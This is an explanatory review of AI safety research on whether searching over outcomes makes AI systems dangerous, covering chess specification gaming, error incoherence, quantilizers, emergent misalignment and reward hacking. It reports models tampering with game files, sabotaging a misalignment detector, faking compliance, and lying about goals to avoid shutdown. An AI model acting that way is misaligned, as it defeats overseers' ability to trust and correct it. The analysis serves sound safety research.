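In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had language models play chess against the engine Stockfish. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models facing defeat, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek R1, edited the files that recorded the game in a substantial fraction of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar tricks only after a hint that normal play would not work.

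Unlike Stockfish, the language models could run commands on the computer, and they knew enough about files to see how editing one would help. The tampering therefore fits the earlier point that search becomes dangerous when a system's world model and available actions extend beyond the task.

The gap between the two groups of models also fits the search claim. The weaker models got a hint that every honest candidate would fail, while the reasoning models apparently worked this out without the hint and then looked for other candidates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also cheat once they had the hint, so the groups may have differed in whether they came up with cheating as a candidate, rather than in whether they rejected it.

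Another explanation is the models' training. Reasoning models are trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which can reward tricks as well as honest solutions, so a model might try to edit the game file because training rewarded similar tricks. Comparing the two groups can't separate these explanations, because the groups differ in both training and amount of reasoning. Separating them would require running o3 or R1 on the same game with its reasoning cut short.

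The setup also made cheating unusually attractive, since the models had a goal and no realistic honest way to reach it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* stresses that the chess study therefore shows what models do when they must choose between honesty and success, not what they do otherwise.

### Random errors and systematic ones

The argument about dangerous plans assumes a system that keeps pushing toward the same wrong result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in that way by giving them the same question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Their measure of "error-incoherence" is the part of the total that comes from variance:

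$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose a program is meant to set a thermostat to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 23, the squared bias is 9, the variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. If another program chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half, the average is correct, the variance is 9 and its error-incoherence is 1. Both programs are wrong by three degrees every time, but only the first looks as if it is pursuing a goal, in this case a warmer room.

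The researchers measured this in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, using science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. A larger share of the error was random on the questions where models reasoned longest. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that used above-average and below-average reasoning. The two groups were similarly accurate, but the longer attempts were considerably more incoherent. On a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt, which supports the suspicion that its answers about survival were partly noise.

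Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning that occurs without a larger budget may be a sign that the attempt is going badly, whereas a larger budget may give the model room to detect mistakes. The effect of the budget was much smaller than the natural variation, so anyone who studies only how long models happen to reason could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what extra reasoning does.

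Larger models were not consistently more coherent either. As Qwen3 models got larger, their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to copy the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they improved faster at identifying the right target than at moving toward it reliably over many steps.

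Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, failures caused by dangerous plans would be less common than defenders of the argument about such plans expect. Taking control from people who are trying to keep it would presumably require many steps toward the same end, and a system that makes inconsistent errors would tend to undo its own progress.

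However, error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise even if the bias stays the same. In the thermostat example, if the squared bias stayed at 9 while the variance rose from 1 to 27, error-incoherence would rise from 10% to 75%, but the program would still push the temperature up as much as before. A model could likewise become much more random on average and still keep a small, consistent tendency to cheat.

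The tasks also left little room for a wrong goal. Most had a correct answer or a set of tests to pass, and Hägele and colleagues believe these targets matched what people wanted. They expect that if developers train a capable model on a badly specified objective, its errors will become mostly systematic, because training will remove the random errors but not the mistake in the objective. The search claim is about cases like this, such as the chess models that edited the game files and were quite effective at the goal as scored.

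Search could reduce randomness. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question cut the variance in proportion to the number averaged, without changing the bias. A planner that checks its position after each step and replans would correct some of its random errors in a similar way. Hägele and colleagues point out that such correction is harder in the physical world, where an agent can't take back an action and try again. This also makes randomness less reassuring, because one irreversible act may do the damage even if the agent wouldn't repeat it.

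### Separating search from training and length

One confound in these results is that a reasoning model has usually had different training from the ordinary model it is compared with, and the training can matter more than the reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, taught small models to reason about safety by training them on chains of thought from stronger ones. The small models learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, and the internal representations of these answers stayed closer to those of the model before this training. Many of the prompts that produced an unsafe answer produced a safe one in more than half of eight attempts. A model's behavior after reasoning therefore depends partly on habits that the reasoning did not create.

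The other confound is that a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects, a ten-step chain will contain at least one such error about 10% of the time, and a 100-step chain about 63% of the time. Misbehaviour could therefore increase with length even if the model isn't searching for advantage.

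An experiment to isolate search would keep the model and the number of tokens fixed and change only what the model writes before it acts:

| Condition | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Description | A detailed account of the situation |
| Rules | The rules and customs that apply, and what they require |
| Search | Several possible actions, with a predicted outcome and a score for each |

The researchers would also include a condition with no reasoning, to measure the effect of writing anything at all. The model would then carry out a real task in a sealed-off computer (a sandbox) where tampering or lying would help it succeed. The researchers would count how often it did either, instead of asking it what it would do. Within the search condition, they would vary the number of actions the model compares, say 2, 8 or 32, while keeping the total length of its reasoning the same.

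Telling a model to score outcomes might make it more ruthless simply by implying that only outcomes matter. The researchers would need to run every condition with two objectives, one that rewards winning and one that also penalises dishonesty. They would also need to check that the model uses what it writes. If they swapped the predicted outcomes of two actions in the text and the model still chose the same action, it must have based its choice on something other than those predictions.

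To hold capability fixed, the experiment would also need a matching set of tasks with no dishonest shortcut. The researchers could then compare misconduct in the search and rules conditions among models and settings that did equally well on the honest tasks. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 430 runs per condition to distinguish a 5% rate of misconduct from a 10% rate, and most of the games above used 100.

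To test what training contributes, researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same problems with the same rewards, letting only one write out its reasoning. They could then test both copies with and without written reasoning. If the copy trained to reason still tampered when it had to act immediately, training would have taught it a policy of tampering that doesn't depend on written reasoning. The network might still be searching internally, however, and limiting written reasoning can't prevent that.

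## Whether imitating humans can yield capability without extreme strategies

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting text that people wrote. If their competence also comes from this imitation, developers might get very capable systems that plan much as people do, without the extreme strategies that a search over outcomes can find. Byrnes thinks this largely describes today's models, but he argues that imitation can't take AI far beyond human knowledge.

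### Two explanations for competence

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* starts by observing that a clod of dirt isn't ruthless, but can't run a company either. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences must pick actions that would almost never come up by chance, so something has to explain how it finds them. Byrnes's two candidate explanations are consequentialism and imitating skilled humans.

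He argues that consequentialism, in which he includes reinforcement learning as well as planning, turns mild objectives into extreme ones. An AI given the objective of making a person happy would maximise the probability that the person is happy, possibly by forcibly drugging them. Similarly, a rule against lying becomes a rule against getting caught lying.

An imitator picks an action because a person would. Byrnes's earlier post *Foom & Doom 2* points out that this imitation is direct in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict human text. If the next letter in the text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" itself. The model doesn't need a motive to copy, whereas people copy each other only when they want to, as when someone takes up skateboarding because a person they admire does it. Most of the people the model copies aren't ruthless, so it picks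 up some of their restraint along with their skill.

Byrnes doesn't expect this restraint to last. He thinks language models that continue to rely on imitation will never get far beyond what people already know, and that somebody will build superintelligence another way. He considers this more likely than somebody getting language models far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks would require a method that draws on consequentialism. He expects ruthlessness by default in both cases.

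The argument depends on there being no third explanation. When a reader asked why there couldn't be one, Byrnes replied that if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is a reason to doubt that a third approach is already in use, but a weak reason to think none exists. Another reader pointed out that people learn a lot from observations that surprise them, which seems to be neither imitation nor a dangerous kind of consequentialism.

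People also complicate the link between consequentialism and ruthlessness, since they pursue distant goals and most of them care about others. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this concern for others to social instincts that evolution gave them. He thinks engineers could probably build something equivalent, but that nobody yet knows how. His claim is therefore that consequentialism leads to ruthlessness by default.

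### The sealed box

To show the limits of imitation, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans were once in a similar position, and they invented language, science and industry with the brains they had in the Pleistocene and no outside help. Byrnes thinks the current kind of language model could not do the same, and he asks what would have to change.

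The models could store their discoveries by writing them down and rereading them, but Byrnes thinks models cope badly with a large body of connected ideas when nothing like it was in their training. They would therefore have to learn the discoveries through further training, which requires some way to choose which ideas to train on. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, each round would build on the mistakes of the last. Byrnes concludes that the selection has to depend on what works, which makes it consequentialist, and that its influence will eventually outweigh that of the human text. If each round added as much new material as the original text contained, human writing would make up half the total after one round and 1% after 99.

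One reader objected that a perfect imitator of humans would invent things too, because humans do. If so, the box would show that language models are imperfect imitators, not that imitation itself is limited. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe before or after he spends a month studying category theory, but not the process by which he learns it. A model that read the diaries of 1,000 students would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it, but he doubts that it would learn how to make sense of a subject nobody had yet invented.

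The reader also suggested that people who could remember only the past hour might still make discoveries by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes replied by imagining a relay of intelligent adults from a century before linear algebra, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. He thinks they would fail, because nobody can learn about matrices, determinants and eigenvectors in an hour and then add something new.

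Another reader objected that, even if the models needed continual training, they could be trained in good character throughout, so that it never became a negligible share of their training. They could also judge new ideas by the values they already had, as people do. He thought this would more likely than not produce "nice AIs", though he was less sure about superintelligence. Byrnes thinks that any learning process reliable enough to run for centuries needs some ground truth to correct it, and that the models would end up maximising that instead.

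However, checking ideas against results does not by itself reward ruthlessness. Byrnes gives the example of a mathematician who tries a proof strategy, fails, and is less likely to try it on similar problems, which he counts as reinforcement learning. The only feedback here is whether the proof works. A civilisation in a box would also have to learn commerce and politics, where cheating sometimes works, so the danger depends on what the feedback covers. The selection in Byrnes's box also happens during training, so if he is right, the example supports the view that optimising for outcomes is dangerous, but does not show that the danger comes specifically from search at runtime.

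### Plans that never come up

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is one account of how a system could be competent without considering extreme plans. In this theory, reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations. A toddler who enjoys juice learns to reach for a glass in front of her, and later to walk to the kitchen to get some. Over time she acquires many such influences on her decisions, or "shards", each active only in some situations. They shape which plans occur to her as well as which she chooses, and none of them is a general desire to maximise reward.

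A delivery driver who is running late may think of taking a shortcut, calling the customer or skipping lunch. She probably won't think of breaking into the company's computer to edit the delivery log, even though nobody has ever punished her for doing that.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 essay, illustrates where such habits act with a robot that is going to make coffee and has a baby in its way. A friendly character can affect which candidate plans the robot generates, so that it never proposes kicking the baby aside. If the idea does come up, the character can still reject it at the scoring stage, because the predicted outcome includes a kicked baby.

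The first protection matters because an omission in the objective causes harm only if some candidate plan exploits it. The delivery program that compared 1,000 plans usually edited the log because about one plan in 1,000 did so. If habit made the exploit as rare as one in a billion, the same search would pick it about once in a million days.

But not thinking of a plan is different from refusing it. If the driver read about someone who edited a log, or a colleague suggested it, she would need a reason to say no. Outcome-based reinforcement learning can also strengthen an exploit that a model has found once by chance.

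Carlsmith addresses refusal in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that training will leave AI systems with strange, inhuman drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing them would destroy humanity. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, grants that the drives may be strange and that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong long-term goal would leave a world with almost nothing people value. But he thinks developers should build AI that follows instructions safely, and that its safety depends mainly on its motives for rejecting dangerous actions.

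Such motives apply to the action itself, so an agent with a rule against lying refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. It therefore has no reason to seize control of the future to minimise lying. Carlsmith argues that these motives don't need to closely resemble human ones, provided they produce safe behaviour in the situations the AI actually meets. He compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

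He recognises that companies will want some AI systems to pursue results over years. An AI meant to make money without breaking the law has a goal that conflicts with its constraint, and it may find a harmful plan that the constraint doesn't rule out. Safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. The arithmetic is the same as for the delivery program's exploit. If an AI's constraints had an independent 99.9% chance of ruling out each way of taking control, they would probably miss at least one once the AI had considered 1,000.

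Carlsmith proposes also restricting the AI's options from outside, so that its scruples have fewer harmful options to rule out. He thinks this could work for systems of intermediate ability, which could then help with safety research. He still thinks it is "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives to restrain AI that is smarter than people. The unblocked-neighbour problem also gives some support to the weak form of the search claim, because the same scruples offer less protection in a system that examines more plans.

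### Amodei's objection and the replies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a related objection to the standard argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He criticises the hidden assumption that an AI model must have a single narrow goal and pursue it in a "clean, consequentialist manner". He says Anthropic's research shows that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives, or personas, from human writing. According to him, later training mostly selects among these, but it can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that it doesn't have to work out the means from the end alone.

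Amodei does not conclude that such models are safe. Imitation can also produce extreme behaviour if a model imitates the wrong character. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide from its reading about morality that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might also have a power-hungry personality, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more generally, may have a similar cause.

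Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals makes no difference. An AI that scored outcomes by adding two points for each paperclip, three for each staple and 1,000 for each giant clock would seek resources just as much as one that scored only paperclips. This answers the part of Amodei's objection about a single goal but not the part about consequentialism, because the AI in the example still scores outcomes and picks the best.

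Mowshowitz also replies that a model's psychological complexity is a way of coping with its limitations, and he expects the complexity to disappear as the limitations do. He says the same happens to people who become sufficiently advanced in one field. He adds that an AI that followed rules or aimed at virtue would still see reasons to gain power.

His analogy with people is doubtful, because experts often deliberate less than novices. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness at once where a student has to reason it out. Chess gives his prediction more support. Search made the Leela network much stronger, and developers of language models have a similar incentive to add it. But Leela only gained skill at chess, which isn't evidence about whether search would override a system's other motives.

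*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes how the override might happen even if Amodei is right about current models. Human writing contains no real examples of a superintelligence. As reinforcement learning makes a model more capable, its character would have to guide choices that people have no concepts for. Being rewarded for solving programming and math problems is also very unlike the way a person grows up, so according to the essay, the resulting values would probably differ from those a person would develop.

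One commenter pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Another thought the model's existing motives would mostly persist, because there would be no moment when it discovered that it was superintelligent and had to guess how to behave. This is plausible if the training rewards honest work. If the training also rewards cheating, the motives that persist may be the ones this training strengthened.

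### What reinforcement learning adds

How much restraint a model keeps may depend on how much of its ability comes from reinforcement learning. *Foom & Doom 2* puts the share that comes from imitation at 99% and supports this with a partly made-up example. In the example, an untrained model has a 1 in 10^50 chance of writing a correct answer to a hard proof question. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, training on ratings from people and AI systems raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%.

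In this example, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10^47, and everything after it multiplies the chance by another 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the total increase. But much of the 10^47 comes from learning to write coherent sentences and notation. The later increase from 0.1% to 30% could still make a useless system useful or a rare harmful strategy routine.

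Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this training lets models solve new problems. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. For a problem that a model gets right with probability p on each attempt, the chance of solving it is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

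Suppose a base model, meaning one without the reinforcement learning, gets each of two problems right 5% of the time. Training raises the first to 60% but lowers the second to zero. The average results would be:

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model is much better than the base model on a single attempt, but it can solve fewer problems overall. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, where the base models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts per problem.

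Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success in mathematics. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. For the base model, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one correct chain of thought. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems it could solve. That method is a form of imitation, so these results fit Byrnes's account well.

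Byrnes also cites a 2025 paper by Karan and Du, who got better answers from base models without further training. Their method favours answers that are already likely under the model, by raising each answer's probability to a power and rescaling. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, raising them to the fourth power makes the split about 84% to 16%. The program approximates this for long answers by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer and either keeping or rejecting the change. On several tests of mathematics, coding and science, the results nearly matched or beat those of reinforcement learning. The method is a runtime search, but it scores text by how likely the model is to write it and does not predict consequences.

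Reinforcement learning may fail to extend a model's range because it has nothing to reward when every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain this with the usual formula for how strongly training favours attempt i:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r over the group of attempts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training reinforces the success. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Self-play in chess avoids this difficulty because one side wins every game that isn't drawn.

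Cai and colleagues therefore found the problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them before applying reinforcement learning. They did this three times. On average, this raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models again had solutions to imitate, so reinforcement learning can't account for all of the gain. But Cai and colleagues mention earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend what models could solve.

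These studies used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and they can't show what much larger training runs do. Their measure of a model's limits is also crude, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A problem the model appears unable to solve may be one it solves only rarely. Byrnes says he might be confused if a model stayed non-ruthless while producing results that its base model had perhaps one chance in 10^100 of producing. No feasible number of samples could measure a probability that small.

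If reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities, today's models get their competence from human examples, and a developer has some reason to expect human-like plans. But this is only partly reassuring, because people have also written about fraud and hacking, and training can draw out the ability to do both. If reinforcement learning instead adds new abilities, a system can go beyond human examples without anyone building a planner into it. This would support Byrnes's fear about consequentialism, but the danger would come from training, which is consistent with the capability claim.

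Proving new theorems is a harder test of how capable imitation can make a system, because the training text can't contain a proof that nobody had found. If a proof-checking program accepts a proof, the proof's logic is sound, though mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A company's announcement of a proof remains unconfirmed until outsiders have checked it. A verified proof of an open problem is good evidence that a system first trained to imitate people can go beyond what they had written.

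It is much weaker evidence about ruthlessness, since the search for a proof can be as isolated from people as a game of chess. Byrnes also asks for more than a single theorem. He asks for whole new fields that build on other new fields without human input, and a proof checker can't identify which new concepts are worth having.

### Searching close to human behaviour

A system could also combine the two approaches by searching only among plans that a person might produce. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, formalized this idea in 2016 as the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution γ, the probability that a person would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by predicted score and keeps the best ones until their combined probability under γ reaches a chosen fraction q. Then it picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q at 10%, it picks from the top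 tenth of the plans a person would choose, as ranked by predicted score.

Each plan that survives becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero. So no plan's probability Q(a) can exceed γ(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that plan a does, and is never negative, then:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

If drivers' own plans cause an average of $2 of damage a day, a quantilizer with q at 10% causes at most $20 a day on average, and one with q at 1% causes at most $200. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't list the kinds of damage or include them in the objective. If one human plan in 1,000 edits the delivery log, a quantilizer with q at 10% edits it at most 1% of the time. With q at 0.1%, the limit rises to 100%, and the quantilizer would always edit the log because the plans that do so are exactly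 the best-scoring 0.1%.

The limit applies to one decision at a time. If people would choose a catastrophic plan once in a billion decisions and q is 0.1%, the risk is at most one in a million per decision, but it could reach 63% over a million decisions. If the system applied a q of 10% separately to each step of a ten-step plan, the factor for the whole plan could be as high as ten billion.

The quantilizer works well for tasks at which people sometimes succeed, but its guarantee becomes useless for tasks far beyond them. If a person would write a working plan to cure cancer once in a trillion attempts, q would have to be around one in a trillion for the quantilizer to find such a plan reliably. The guarantee would then allow a trillion times the harm of ordinary human plans. The quantilizer therefore doesn't escape the difficulty that Byrnes describes.

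Developers more often penalize the average divergence from human-like behaviour, as in the Diplomacy program Cicero, but this gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer does. A system could raise the chance of a catastrophic plan from one in a million to 10% at a divergence of about 1.1 nats, which is less than best-of-ten selection can produce. A quantilizer with q at 10% could raise that chance to at most one in 100,000.

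Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell raised a deeper objection in 2024. In practice, the base distribution comes from a model that predicts people, and even a good model's predictions are uncertain in situations unlike its training data. The model must therefore assign some probability to many simple patterns of behaviour, including ones that no person would follow. An agent could create an unprecedented situation and then pursue its reward in some simple way with little penalty.

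If the predictor assigns a one-in-a-million probability to such a pattern continuing from that point on, following it gives the agent a total divergence of about 14, whether it continues for ten steps or ten million, because the predictor assigns a higher probability to the pattern as it continues. The quantilizer has a similar weakness. If people would choose a catastrophic plan once in a trillion times but the predictor's estimate is once in a million, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1% could choose it as often as once in 1,000 times.

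The argument describes an idealised predictor, and the paper says that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. It proposes a more cautious rule, under which an agent avoids anything the person might not do, given what the predictor knows. Such an agent would hold back most in unfamiliar situations, where people would most want help from an AI that knows more than they do.

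## Harm from capable systems that do not search over outcomes

According to the strong form of the search claim, a system that never compares predicted outcomes may do damage, but it won't permanently end human control. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on that scale, so arguments against the claim have to rest on how one could happen. A model might learn malice as a habit, or a forecast might bring about the event it predicts. People might supply the goals and plans and use AI only for its skill. Or many limited systems might gradually take over the work that gives people influence.

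### Malice learned as a habit

A model that imitates people can pick up their restraint, but it can also imitate the villains in their writing. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and in some it expressed a wish to kill people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

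The rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions the researchers chose afterwards because they had drawn out interesting behaviour, but only 6% on the 48 questions registered in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026).

Other narrow training has the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports this effect in models trained on wrong advice about health, law and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

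To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. They worked in three steps:

1. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, and kept 1,000 whose activity had risen.
2. They strengthened each of these in the original model and checked whether it began to give malicious answers.
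3. They weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models and checked whether the malice went away.

Ten features passed both tests. The one that most strongly controlled the behaviour seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Training the insecure-code model on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the malice. The malice therefore seems more like a persona the model could already produce than a new goal.

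Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of such characters and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. Apparently the training data has to include answers written in the villain's manner.

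Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It tended to appear after a model had mostly learned the coding task, so the researchers could avoid it by stopping training early, though the models lost an average of 7% of their task performance. By contrast, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 27% to 35% of cases after fine-tuning in medicine, finance and sports.

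Scoring methods explain some of the spread. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) changed only the judging model and its cut-off, and the misalignment rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of 6% may therefore reflect little more than unusual training. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that the model it examines no longer filters its answers and has moved back toward plain text prediction.

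None of these explanations involves comparing outcomes, so the experiments are good evidence that harmful behaviour can come from habit. They are weak evidence about catastrophe, because recommending a bank robbery is not the same as carrying one out. A habit could do great damage if a single act were enough and the model had the means to carry it out. Suppose 100,000 copies of one model control industrial equipment, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of sabotaging it on a given day. There would be about ten acts of sabotage a day, without any plan behind them. Taking permanent control from people who resist would be much harder by habit alone.

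### From cheating to sabotage

Few developers would deliberately train a model on flawed code, but many train models on tasks that accidentally reward cheating. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with imagined criminals and fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

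Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting, prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. Strict warnings against cheating made it worse.

This result fits a learned pattern better than a learned goal of getting high scores. Training rewarded the model for cheating whether or not it had permission. If the model had simply learned to pursue high scores, permission should have made little difference to how far its misbehavior went. Permission seems to have changed what kind of character cheating implied.

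In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiment with an open Llama model. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail and cheating was rewarded. The model learned to exit before the tests ran, or to recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs. Its misalignment score rose as it learned to cheat, but inoculation prompts kept the score close to that of models that never cheated.

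They then tried to get the same protection in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers came to reflect this view and defend it in debate. But after the model learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour instead of breaking it. If so, a model's answers about cheating are a poor guide to how learning to cheat will change its behaviour.

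A model that learns to cheat does not always become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues trained a model that hacked its rewards on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

Search over outcomes can also return once a model has learned to misbehave. When somebody asked Anthropic's model about its goals, it carried out a short consequentialist search in its chain of thought. It reasoned privately that admitting its aim of hacking the company's servers would get it shut down, and then wrote a plausible lie.

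A 2026 follow-up at Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by Qi, Wright and colleagues, gives defenders of the search claim more evidence. The researchers trained a model in 80 environments where it could cheat. The model took harmful actions to satisfy a grader but seemed well behaved where no grader was apparent. This looks more like pursuing an objective than having a malicious character, so learning to cheat can apparently lead to either.

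### Forecasts that cause what they predict

A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world, because people react to what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing this year and its customers trust a forecasting system. If the system publishes a figure above 50%, they withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 99%. Write f(p) for the real chance of failure after the system publishes p. The forecast is accurate when:

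$$p = f(p)$$

Both 30% and 99% satisfy this. An accurate forecast of probability p has an average squared error, a common way to score forecasts, of p(1 − p). That is 0.21 for the 30% forecast and about 0.01 for the 99% forecast, because a nearly certain collapse is easier to predict than an uncertain one. If training scores published forecasts against later events, it will favour the 99% forecast, which ruins the bank.

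The system can cause this harm without intending to ruin anyone or comparing the two futures at runtime. Outcomes shape its behaviour through training. Training it only on old records would remove this particular incentive, because new forecasts can't change the past. Rumours have started bank runs for centuries, so the effect is familiar, but nobody has shown that it could grow into a catastrophe for humanity.

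A predictor might also reproduce a dangerous agent's plans. Suppose researchers ask a very capable model to continue an article, dated 2045, that describes a cure for a disease. The model estimates a 70% chance that an AI wrote the article and a 10% chance that an AI author would be hostile. About 7% of its continuations would then be what a hostile AI would write, perhaps a treatment with a delayed and deadly side effect. The model would have no hostile aim, and its prediction could be accurate.

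Experiments support only part of this story. Models can take on villainous characters. For example, after Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, its chain of thought sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. This does not show that a model could work out the plans of an agent smarter than any whose writing it was trained on.

Search is harder to rule out here than in the bank example. A model that predicts a planner accurately has to match choices the planner makes by comparing outcomes. It might run the comparison internally or have learned to approximate the result, as the chess networks did.

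### When people supply the goals

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. A system with only the capability can also do harm if a person supplies the planning and awareness. Stuxnet, a computer worm with no aims of its own, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the operation.

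An intelligence agency could use a much more capable AI in a similar way. Its staff would decide which foreign networks to enter, when to act and when to hide, while the system did each technical task better than any specialist. If a small group used such a system to gain permanent power over everyone else, most of humanity would lose control of its future, as it would in an AI takeover.

People could use AI to seize power sooner than an AI could take over, because this requires less of the AI. It might also be easier to detect, since the people involved have to communicate with one another and each of them can direct only so many systems. It is less certain that their power would last, because rulers die and quarrel, though AI could reduce the number of people they depend on.

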